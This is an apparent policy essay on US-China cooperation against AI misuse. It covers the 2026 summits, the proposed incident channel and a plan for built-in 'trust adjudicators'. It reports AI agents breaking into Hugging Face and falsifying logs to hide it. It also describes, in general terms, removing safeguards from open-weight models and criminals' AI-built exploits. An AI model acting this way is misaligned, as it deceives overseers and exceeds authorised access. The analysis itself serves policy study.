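# US-China cooperation as a restraint on bad actors in AI

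## Who counts as a bad actor and how such actors can be restrained

The claim is that joint action by the United States and China is the best restraint on people who would use artificial intelligence (AI) to do serious harm. Supporting it requires showing that joint action would help more than the alternatives, not just that it would help. The alternatives include each government acting alone, a wider group of countries acting together, and better protection for the targets such people want to attack.

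The idea entered official language in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that, during that month's summit in Beijing, the US and China planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. By the end of September, the two countries had also agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for AI incidents.

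*AI risks from non-state actors*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, collects essays by members of a Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Track II dialogues are talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, argues in the collection that the United States and China have a "unique capacity and responsibility" to reduce the risk from non-state actors. Zheng Lefeng, replying to him, calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient.

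### Who the bad actors are

From here on, "bad actor" means anyone who uses AI to cause serious harm on purpose, whether a person, a group, a company or a government. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as the intentional use of AI "to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They concede that the concept is political because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful.

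The two governments use "bad actor" in a narrower sense. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that the protocol would make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This excludes all governments, including those of the US and China. The claim that US-China cooperation can restrain bad actors is much easier to defend in this narrow sense than in the wide one.

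Non-state actors, such as criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and lone attackers, do not act for any government. Most of them are short of skill, money or staff, so a cheap and capable AI assistant makes a bigger difference to them than to an army. Their motives differ, which affects how they can be restrained. A gang wants money and the freedom to spend it, while a terrorist may not care whether he survives.

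Smaller states, meaning all governments except those of the US and China, have intelligence services and can shelter hackers from foreign police. They also have trade and bank accounts that larger countries can threaten. States and gangs are often hard to distinguish, since a government can hire criminals or leave them alone. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that criminal groups and "state-associated attackers" both already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

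The major powers, the United States and China, may themselves be bad actors. Anderljung and Hazell's examples of misuse include the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition against the Uyghurs of Xinjiang, a persecution that may amount to crimes against humanity, according to a UN report. They also discuss autonomous weapons, which several militaries have adopted while negotiations to limit them have largely stalled. If the major powers count as bad actors, the claim that US-China cooperation can restrain such actors depends on two of them to do the restraining, and one rival claim starts from this objection.

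A company can itself be a bad actor, as when a developer builds an app solely to undress people in photographs, but far more often it makes or rents out a tool that somebody else misuses. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, places private companies, online platforms and individual developers between state regulation and non-state use, and concludes that commitments between states are not enough on their own. Companies are the actors that a government can most easily reach, because they have offices, licences and shareholders.

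### Harm that nobody intended

AI agents are systems that use tools and the internet to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human oversight. In 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with models from the American developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes this case and another in which an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal.

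The term "bad actor" fits such agents badly because nobody intended the harm, and misuse requires intent. The threat of prison also can't deter a program. It can deter only the company that ran the program, and the company's fault is carelessness. Bengio and colleagues accordingly classify malicious use separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control over an AI system.

The governments nevertheless discuss both in the same talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the texts of September 2026, which provide a channel for "SI incidents" in the American version and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither text limits the channel to deliberate attacks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she expects it to handle accidents during AI research as well as deliberate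 attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent entering websites without permission is a likely trigger for a call.

Treating these threats together is practical, because when a hospital's computers go down, nobody knows in the first hours whether a gang, a foreign intelligence service or a runaway AI agent is responsible, and the same people have to respond in each case. At the first official talks on AI risk, in Geneva in 2024, the American side raised runaway AI and the Chinese side dismissed it as academic, according to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, still wants everything on one agenda. His *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) lists threats between states, threats from non-state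 actors, and AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers usually keep their frontier models on their own servers and let customers send in requests. This allows them to filter answers, keep logs and close accounts.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, users could turn off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)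 puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, though the gap varies by capability.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group the model and comparing its results with those of a group that has, say, only an internet connection. A model can produce alarming output without providing much uplift. In 2021, two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of a drug-discovery program and ran it for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell stress in their account of the case that somebody would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and spread it. Uplift therefore depends on what the person already has, and a chemist with a laboratory would get more from that list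 than a teenager would.

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs so that it picks up that model's abilities. A developer can use it to copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining the weights, so keeping the weights secret does not by itself prevent copying.

Export controls are government limits on selling chips, equipment or services abroad. The United States imposed broad controls on AI chips bound for China in October 2022. Four years later, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time also for overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Washington has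 also used export controls on AI models, ordering the American developer Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two of them.

### Five ways to restrain someone

A government or company can deny a wrongdoer the means to cause harm, detect what he is doing, deter him by making the attempt seem not worthwhile, punish him afterwards, or defend the target so that the attempt fails. Anderljung and Hazell arrange such measures along the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires a capability, uses it and causes harm, and society then responds. Denial works at the beginning of the chain, defence in the middle and punishment at the end. Detection supports all three, because a wrongdoer must be noticed before he can be cut off, stopped or arrested. The other measures also deter people who are still deciding whether to act.

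Societies mostly prefer to act late in the chain of misuse, because by then they know more about who did what. Early measures catch innocent users too. Anderljung and Hazell express the trade-off as the product of two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the share of misuse a measure stops divided by the share of legitimate use it stops. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a criminal, and each criminal request does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The first ratio is then about 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of criminal requests and 1% of ordinary ones makes the second ratio 90. The product is 9, so the harm the filter prevents is nine times the value it destroys. If the filter blocks 20% of ordinary requests instead, the product drops to 0.45 and the filter does more damage than it prevents.

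Hacking is hard for such filters to catch because a criminal and a security engineer may ask the same question in the same words. The case for denial is stronger when the possible harm is very large and the later measures are weak. This is the usual argument for keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, and Anderljung and Hazell think it partly explains the American chip controls.

Some criminal gangs want AI models that can find flaws in software. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to build a working attack on a flaw previously unknown to the software's makers. This was the first confirmed case of its kind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The flaw let an attacker get past the second login step in a popular tool for administering computers. The gang planned to use the attack on a mass scale, but its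 own mistakes probably got in the way.

One way to restrain bad actors is to deny them capable models, and a single company can do part of this alone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. A criminal gang would then try another supplier. Chan calls this search for the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage". *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that Google did not believe the criminals in that campaign had used its own model, Gemini, and did not identify the one they did use. The gang could also wait for an open-weight model. If the 3-to-12-month lag for such models held for this skill, one comparable to Mythos would appear between July 2026 and April 2027, quite possibly from China, where MacCarthy and Schonander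 find that almost all models are open. Once Chinese developers have a model nearly as good, denial therefore requires the Chinese government's help as well, and that help must come before the model is released, because access to it can't be withheld afterwards.

A developer that checks its customers' identities and keeps logs can detect an account that repeatedly probes other people's login pages. One country can manage this alone as long as the attackers use its services. If they run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer can't see them, and the only traces are at the victim's end. If the accounts or servers are abroad, a second government has to help. Chan proposes that Washington and Beijing share the prompts and patterns of behaviour that known attackers have left behind. He also considers an attacker who makes an attack look like the other country's work, in which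 case a quick conversation between the two governments could prevent a false accusation.

US law provides for up to ten years in prison for some unauthorised access to computers. A gang in Ohio has reason to fear that penalty, but a gang in a country that will not extradite its citizens has less. Deterring the second gang requires help from the government of the country where it lives, which may be neither the US nor China. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes such a case. Early in 2026, a financially motivated, Russian-speaking attacker of modest skill used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries.

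To punish the gang, the same government has to make the arrest, or at least allow it. Other countries can freeze the gang's money or sanction its members, which is worth doing but leaves them free. The US and China have worked together against cybercrime and drug trafficking before, though Chan describes that cooperation as limited.

The gang's victims can *defend* themselves without a foreign government's help. Google told the maker of the administration tool about the flaw, and the maker issued a patch. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems first. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Much defence is more routine. The attacker in the AWS case got in through management ports left open to the internet and weak passwords with no second login step, rather than through a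 flaw in the firewalls. The owners could have fixed these weaknesses themselves. Foreign help would still protect more systems, since the same software is used around the world and a patch protects only those who install it.

### Four positions and the questions between them

Supporters of joint restraint hold that the two governments with the most advanced AI can close off a gang's options only by acting together. A second group wants the United States to keep its lead and concede nothing in a bargain. Bessent takes this view when he calls the American laboratories' advantage the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A third group sees the major powers as the main threat and doubts that an agreement between them would restrain the worst offenders. A fourth relies on other countries, domestic law and better defences, which can go ahead whether or not Washington and Beijing are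 talking to each other.

The four disagree about whether states or non-state actors do more harm with AI, and whether the US and Chinese governments control enough of the technology to restrain bad actors. They also disagree about whether governments that distrust each other can cooperate on AI, and whether agreements between major powers bind the powers that make them.

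## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

The United States and China have no treaty on AI. After a meeting each government publishes its own account, and officials then add to it in interviews and speeches. Both governments have written down only a few understandings in matching terms, and these are the firmest. The evidence for several of the more ambitious understandings, including the plan aimed most directly at non-state actors, is Bessent's own statements.

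### The talks of 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but produced no joint statement and set no date for a second round. The White House reported that the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither side mentioned non-state actors in its account.

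In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, making it one of the better-documented understandings between them. It includes no way for either government to check that the other keeps its word. It also covers only the two governments' own nuclear weapons, so it does nothing to restrain criminals or terrorists who use AI.

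### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026 for a summit with Xi Jinping. At the summit, Bessent promised a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the meeting helped make the handling of AI issues more pragmatic.

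The protocol is the closest officials have come since 2024 to proposing joint restraint, meaning measures the two governments take together to stop others from using AI to do serious harm. But a company can ignore best practices unless its own government makes them compulsory, and they come too late for open-weight models already released. Neither government appears to have published the protocol, and it is not in their September texts on AI.

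The next step came on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for the eighth round of trade talks, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry's description of the AI session as the first held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also places the exchanges within trade consultations. Diplomats and national security officials had held the Geneva talks. Trade negotiators meet more often and have the attention of both presidents, which helps, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks as well.

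The details of the discussions come from the American side. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), an Arabic news report, adds that Bessent gave two examples of the risks under discussion: AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state actors. By his account, non-state actors were still a topic in September. The Chinese commerce ministry's account, as Global Times relays it, does not list the risks.

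### The September texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the White House issued a fact sheet, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its sentences on AI. China issued a list of eight results, which its state news agency, Xinhua, published as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh on that list.

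| | American text, from The Korea Times | Chinese text, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
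| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of an agreement on the name |

Apart from the name, the two texts are so similar that the governments must have negotiated the wording. The dialogue and the incident channel are therefore the best-documented commitments on AI of 2026, but they are modest. In the dialogue, the governments have promised to exchange views, which requires neither to change anything at home. Neither text mentions non-state actors or defines an incident.

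The one open disagreement is over what to call AI. Trump announced on 22 September that his administration would call it "super intelligence", and after the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), went no further than saying that China respects the American choice. The ministry suggested that the parties seek consensus as the technology develops, so it apparently does not think they have one yet.

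The difference in terms could affect what the channel covers. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human. If officials ever read "SI incidents" in that sense, the American text would exclude most criminal use of AI, such as a gang using an ordinary chatbot to write fraudulent emails, while the Chinese text would still cover it. This reading is unlikely because the administration uses SI as a name for all AI, but neither text contains a definition, which would make it easier to rule out.

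China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further than the written results when he told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Taken at face value, this is the closest thing in the record to a shared commitment on bad actors. But it does not appear in China's own list of eight results or in the American sentences on the dialogue and the channel. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, which sets out both governments' accounts, attributes the call to prevent misuse and abuse to Xi, speaking in the White House talks, so Xi may have proposed it without Trump agreeing to it. The phrase is also unclear about whose misuse is meant, and could cover a gang, a government that uses AI against its own citizens or, from Beijing's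 point of view, the American military.

Within days, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. That position may still leave room for the two governments to work together to keep models from criminals, but the administration seems less likely to accept common rules for developers or an outside body to check on them.

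Most observers thought the summit's results were small. The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026), though some analysts it cites thought the working-level mechanisms were worth having. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow, according to VOA.

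### November 2026

In November, Bessent returned to the subject in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices "for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected exchanges on keeping human judgment in control of the technology.

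The May promise also concerned best practices, but those were meant to keep models from non-state actors. The passages that Sputnik quotes are about best practices for testing and do not mention non-state actors. Testing can still serve the May aim, since a developer that finds a dangerous skill in a model can withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But that requires someone to act on the test results, and Bessent spoke of exchanging methods and did not mention common rules for models that fail. He used the word "expect", so the exchange itself had not yet happened.

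Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They talked for about an hour, in the same week that Washington tightened its chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three published accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

The Chinese account is the most cautious. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate in guarding against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not report that Trump agreed.

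Bessent claimed more, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, he ranked the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip. According to VOA, however, no written statement released after the talks includes it. The understanding is therefore formally weaker than the one of November 2024, although it would cover far more. The 2024 statement dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons, while military decisions made with AI range from choosing a target to routing a supply truck. "Involved" could also mean anything from making the decision to glancing at a screen. Like the 2024 statement, the new understanding would restrain only the two governments.

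Trump made the broadest claim. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", although he had previously insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He was also facing criticism at the time over a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Guardrails could mean a ban on releasing certain models, or only the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had described ten days earlier. So far they are just an intention Trump has announced, and the Chinese account of the meeting in Global Times does not use the word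 "guardrails".

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. VOA reported beforehand that it would probably happen around or during the APEC summit, and experts told VOA they would count it a success if the two sides exchanged information about recent incidents, their safety practices and their views of the risks. As of late November, neither government appears to have announced such a session or published anything from one. The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" simply meant the presidents' own meeting. If so, the governments kept their promise, but AI got only part of an hour-long meeting that also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran. The presidents' next chance to put something in writing should be the G20 summit in Miami in December.

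In Shenzhen, the two sides did reach one procedural agreement, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The presidents had adopted a version of that phrase in May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The plan would be a natural place for the incident channel or the guardrails, but neither government has promised to include them.

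### What the incident channel still needs

The September texts commit the governments to establishing a channel but do not describe it. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Arab48 adds that the White House has not specified which agencies would run it.

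Mandatory incident reporting is missing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Suppose a gang rents an AI agent from an American company and uses it to shut down a hospital in Chengdu, and the company notices and closes the account. The hospital can be warned only if the company first tells the US government. A report invites lawsuits and bad publicity, so the company has reasons to keep quiet. If it says nothing, Washington won't know there is a warning to pass on.

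A reporting duty on AI companies would still miss attacks that use open-weight models. Only the victims see those attacks, and a hospital's staff, for example, may not know that AI was involved. To cover these attacks, the duty would have to extend to victims, or at least to hospitals, power companies and others whose failure endangers lives.

Once the US government has the report, officials must decide whether the case is serious enough to pass on, which is why Triolo wants the two sides to agree on a threshold. The American proposal in New York covered incidents that amount to national security threats, and the shutdown of one hospital might not qualify. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, and gives a hospital shutdown as an example. A national security threshold would miss most cybercrime, which consists of many thefts, each too small to concern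 a national security official. A threshold based on harm already done would also exclude attacks that a company discovers before a gang has used them, when a warning is most useful. But a very low threshold would produce so many routine warnings that officials could miss the serious ones.

The channel also needs people to send warnings and people in Beijing who can understand them. Triolo expects it to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The trade negotiators who set up the channel are poorly placed to judge whether an agent is still running or how to stop it. The staff would also need a quick way to reach senior officials. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance.

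The hardest problem may be deciding what to put in the message. To protect the hospital, its staff need to know which flaw the agent exploited. If the software's maker hasn't issued a patch, telling the Chinese government about the flaw also gives Chinese intelligence a way into every American computer that runs the same software. American officials would be equally tempted to exploit a flaw that China reported to them. A message can also reveal how the sender detected the attack, or what an unreleased model can do. Leaving out such details makes the warning less useful. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

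Military arrangements between the two countries are more developed than the AI channel, which has no published rules and no known working group of its own. The two militaries have written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and their officers meet every year to review how each side has applied them, most recently in Shanghai in November. Global Times reports that a separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

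Even a complete channel would only partly restrain bad actors. It would help a government detect an attack and help the victim defend against it, and it could stop one government from blaming the other for a gang's attack, but it would not prevent anyone from obtaining an AI model. According to Sputnik, Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly, though neither September text requires a government to send a warning.

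### What the two governments have promised about bad actors

In writing, Washington and Beijing have committed to talk about the risks of AI and to set up a way to tell each other about incidents. Attacks by non-state actors fit both commitments, although neither text names them. Three promises go further (Bessent's protocol, Wang's joint prevention of misuse and Trump's guardrails), but the only public evidence for each is one official's description. None of the published wording commits either government to withhold a dangerous model, test open-weight models before release, share data about suspicious accounts or arrest anyone.

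The two governments have been much more specific about drugs than about AI. According to the item just above AI on China's September list, as reported by Xinhua, the two countries' police jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and caught dozens of suspects. The United States also welcomed Chinese export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to ABC News. The export controls are a form of denial, and the arrests are a form of punishment. AI models are harder to control than chemicals because anyone can copy them, but the drug measures show how much detail the two governments can agree on when they want to stop criminals.

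Some police cooperation between the two countries may already reach people who misuse AI. In September the presidents told their law enforcement agencies to keep working together against transnational crime, according to Wang's briefing in Xinhua. In Shenzhen, Xi said that cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced results and could go deeper, Global Times reports. Under those arrangements, the two countries' police could pursue a gang that uses AI voice cloning for fraud, even without an agreement about AI.

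## The case for joint restraint by the United States and China

Police cooperation usually catches a gang after it has robbed people. Supporters of joint restraint want the two governments to act earlier, before attackers get hold of a dangerous AI capability. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI makes small groups of attackers far more dangerous than they used to be.
2. Such attackers threaten both the United States and China.
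3. The two countries hold most of the world's advanced AI, meaning both the models and the computing power behind them.
4. Neither country can keep dangerous AI from attackers by itself, because people whom American developers turn away can go to Chinese ones, and the other way round.

If all four premises are true, each government needs something that only the other can provide, but it doesn't follow that the two governments together are enough. An attacker might use a model from a third country, or one already copied onto his own machine. The argument needs a fifth premise, that Washington and Beijing acting together would leave attackers with no good alternative. Zheng Lefeng makes this objection in the Brookings collection. He expects attackers to look for the least regulated system anywhere, which may be in neither country.

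### How well the premises hold

New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman illustrates the first premise in *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), a column from the days before the Beijing summit, carried by the Oman Observer. He imagines two men in a cave who could attack any society's critical infrastructure with a laptop, the latest AI models and a satellite internet terminal.

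Zheng argues that such men would be hard to stop. Counterterrorism officers find their targets by following physical materials, money and chains of command. A group that uses AI can do more without recruiting more people, so it leaves less to follow. Qi Haotian, also writing for Brookings, adds that a capable model is rarely enough by itself. He thinks AI tools for designing organisms are most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily.

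The premise is better supported for hacking, where criminals have already used AI to build a working attack, than for weapons of mass destruction. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024) that no one knows how likely such catastrophes are or what to do about them. He had just spent a week discussing the subject with former officials and industry leaders.

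The second premise is true but insufficient. Both countries have power grids, banks and hospitals that a gang could attack, but Beijing has reason to restrain Chinese developers on this ground only if it expects their models to hurt China. A gang that uses a Chinese model only against American hospitals does Beijing little harm. Supporters can reply that a developer who publishes a model cannot control whom its users attack. Chinese officials seem to accept part of this argument. China's AI safety governance framework of September 2025 warns that open-source models make misuse easier to spread, and that AI could lower the barriers to building chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

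Kyle Chan supports the third premise by arguing that American and Chinese laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models and that the two countries also have the most powerful computing clusters. Their shares are unequal, and a report quoted by China Daily attributes 24.2% of the notable models of 2024 to China. Hosting a laboratory also doesn't give a government control over what the laboratory has already published, which weakens the step from the third premise to the fifth.

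### Why a rival would help

Two rivals can both want to keep something from everyone else even if they don't trust each other. Allison and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, made this argument in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, October 2023), and Allison restated it the following year. In the Cold War, he writes, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have preferred to be the only nuclear power, then one of two, then one of a few. They therefore worked together to stop the weapons from spreading while still competing in everything else.

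The same ranking gives a rough test for AI. Joint restraint is worthwhile for a government if the harm it expects restraint to prevent is greater than what it would lose by restraint. Suppose a government puts the expected harm from wider spread at 100. If joint restraint would prevent half of that harm, the government should accept any loss below 50. If copies of the model are already everywhere and restraint would prevent only a twentieth, it should accept no loss above 5. A limit on publication would hurt China more than the United States, because most Chinese developers compete by publishing their models, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs private.

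Governments have helped rivals with safety before when it suited them. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say this happened because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accidental war and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. A shared AI safeguard would have to meet the same two conditions.

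In his 2024 essay, Allison wants the two governments to explore arms control for AI and look for what he calls islands of shared interest, but he proposes no particular limit. He also reports that the American security community almost unanimously believes the United States must stay ahead in AI. He thinks the United States can do this while negotiating with China, because the Cold War powers raced and negotiated at the same time. He concedes that the comparison has a serious weakness, because governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI and decide for themselves which risks to take. A president who agrees to a limit on AI must therefore still impose it on those companies. Allison dismisses nationalising them as "sheer fantasy".

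Some former US officials offer another reason for talks that has little to do with criminals. They think the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That may help persuade American sceptics, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send delegates who reveal little.

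### The Friedman-Mundie proposal

The most ambitious plan comes from Friedman and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Friedman sets it out in his 2025 column *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, quoting Mundie at length.

Friedman bases his case on trade as much as on crime. He thinks an American would refuse a Chinese artificial hip that uses AI to learn how its owner moves and adjusts itself, unless the two countries had agreed on rules for every device of that kind. As AI goes into more products, he expects each country to treat the other's exports as Americans have treated TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, until they trade little except soybeans and soy sauce. He also expects criminals and terrorists to adopt AI early, and thinks they will destabilise both countries long before the two governments go to war.

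The plan rests on Mundie's belief that only AI can regulate AI, because human officials are too slow. Every AI system the two countries build would contain a "trust adjudicator". The adjudicator would check every action before the system carried it out, whether a person ordered the action or the system chose it, and block any that failed the check.

The adjudicator would first apply national law, since all countries forbid theft, fraud and murder. Where no written law applied, it would use shared moral beliefs such as honesty, fairness and respect for human life, which Mundie calls *doxa*, an ancient Greek word for common belief. Mundie and colleagues tried to teach a language model such beliefs by training it on 200 fables from two countries. Friedman describes the experiment as small but promising, but gives no figures.

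If a gang told an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers and lock the patients' records, the adjudicator would stop the agent at the first filter, because both countries' laws forbid this. If the gang instead told a chatbot to befriend a lonely widower and flatter him into lending money, the gang might not be breaking any law. The adjudicator would have to decide whether the flattery was dishonest enough to block.

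Three working groups would build all this, on the model of nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow. One would handle the technology, another would draft laws and regulations for adopting it, and the third would recruit other countries through diplomacy. Washington and Beijing would then announce a zone of trusted AI. Anyone who wanted to trade with them or connect to their systems would have to use compliant systems.

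Friedman admits that this "may be impossible", because the machines may already be learning to evade controls and Americans may be too divided to build anything of the kind. He answers critics by asking what the world will look like in five years without it.

### Who writes the rules, and who can remove them

The column is ambiguous about which laws the adjudicator would enforce. If the adjudicator enforced only what all countries forbid, the two governments could probably agree on a list, but the list would be short and vague. If it enforced the law of whichever country the system was running in, it would become a tool for that country's government. Friedman leans towards the second reading when he asks that any AI abide by the rules of its host country. Chinese courts have imprisoned peaceful critics for inciting subversion. Under that reading, an American company would have to build an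 adjudicator that applied Chinese law in China and so refused to help such a critic write a leaflet.

Many crimes also cross borders. A man in one country may rent a server in another to attack a bank in a third, and the column doesn't settle whose law the adjudicator would then apply. Even where the law is clear, an adjudicator inside a hacker's computer has no reliable way to confirm whether a hospital has hired him to test its network.

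Someone would also have to write the moral filter, which means choosing the fables and deciding what happens when honesty and respect for life conflict. These choices would probably fall to the technical and legal working groups, which would at first include only the founding countries. Other countries could join later, but they would have little power to object because their access to the two largest AI markets would be at stake.

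A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep an adjudicator in place, because customers never touch the software. But someone who downloads an open-weight model controls everything on his machine, so he can remove the adjudicator. If it is a separate program, he can delete it, as users did with Stable Diffusion's filter. If the developer trained it into the model, the user can train the model further until it stops refusing. Monitoring the places where people share altered models would not easily make up for this, at least in biology. Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii, describes open-source communities for biological AI whose members mostly work under pseudonyms, without formal oversight.

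The trading zone doesn't solve this, because it works by putting pressure on companies, which want customers, and on governments, which want trade. A gang breaking into a hospital's network doesn't seek permission to connect, and it can make a model stripped of its safeguards look like an ordinary computer user. The zone would keep honest suppliers compliant and make it harder for unskilled criminals to find a tool they can use without modifying it, but it would do much less against people who know how to modify one.

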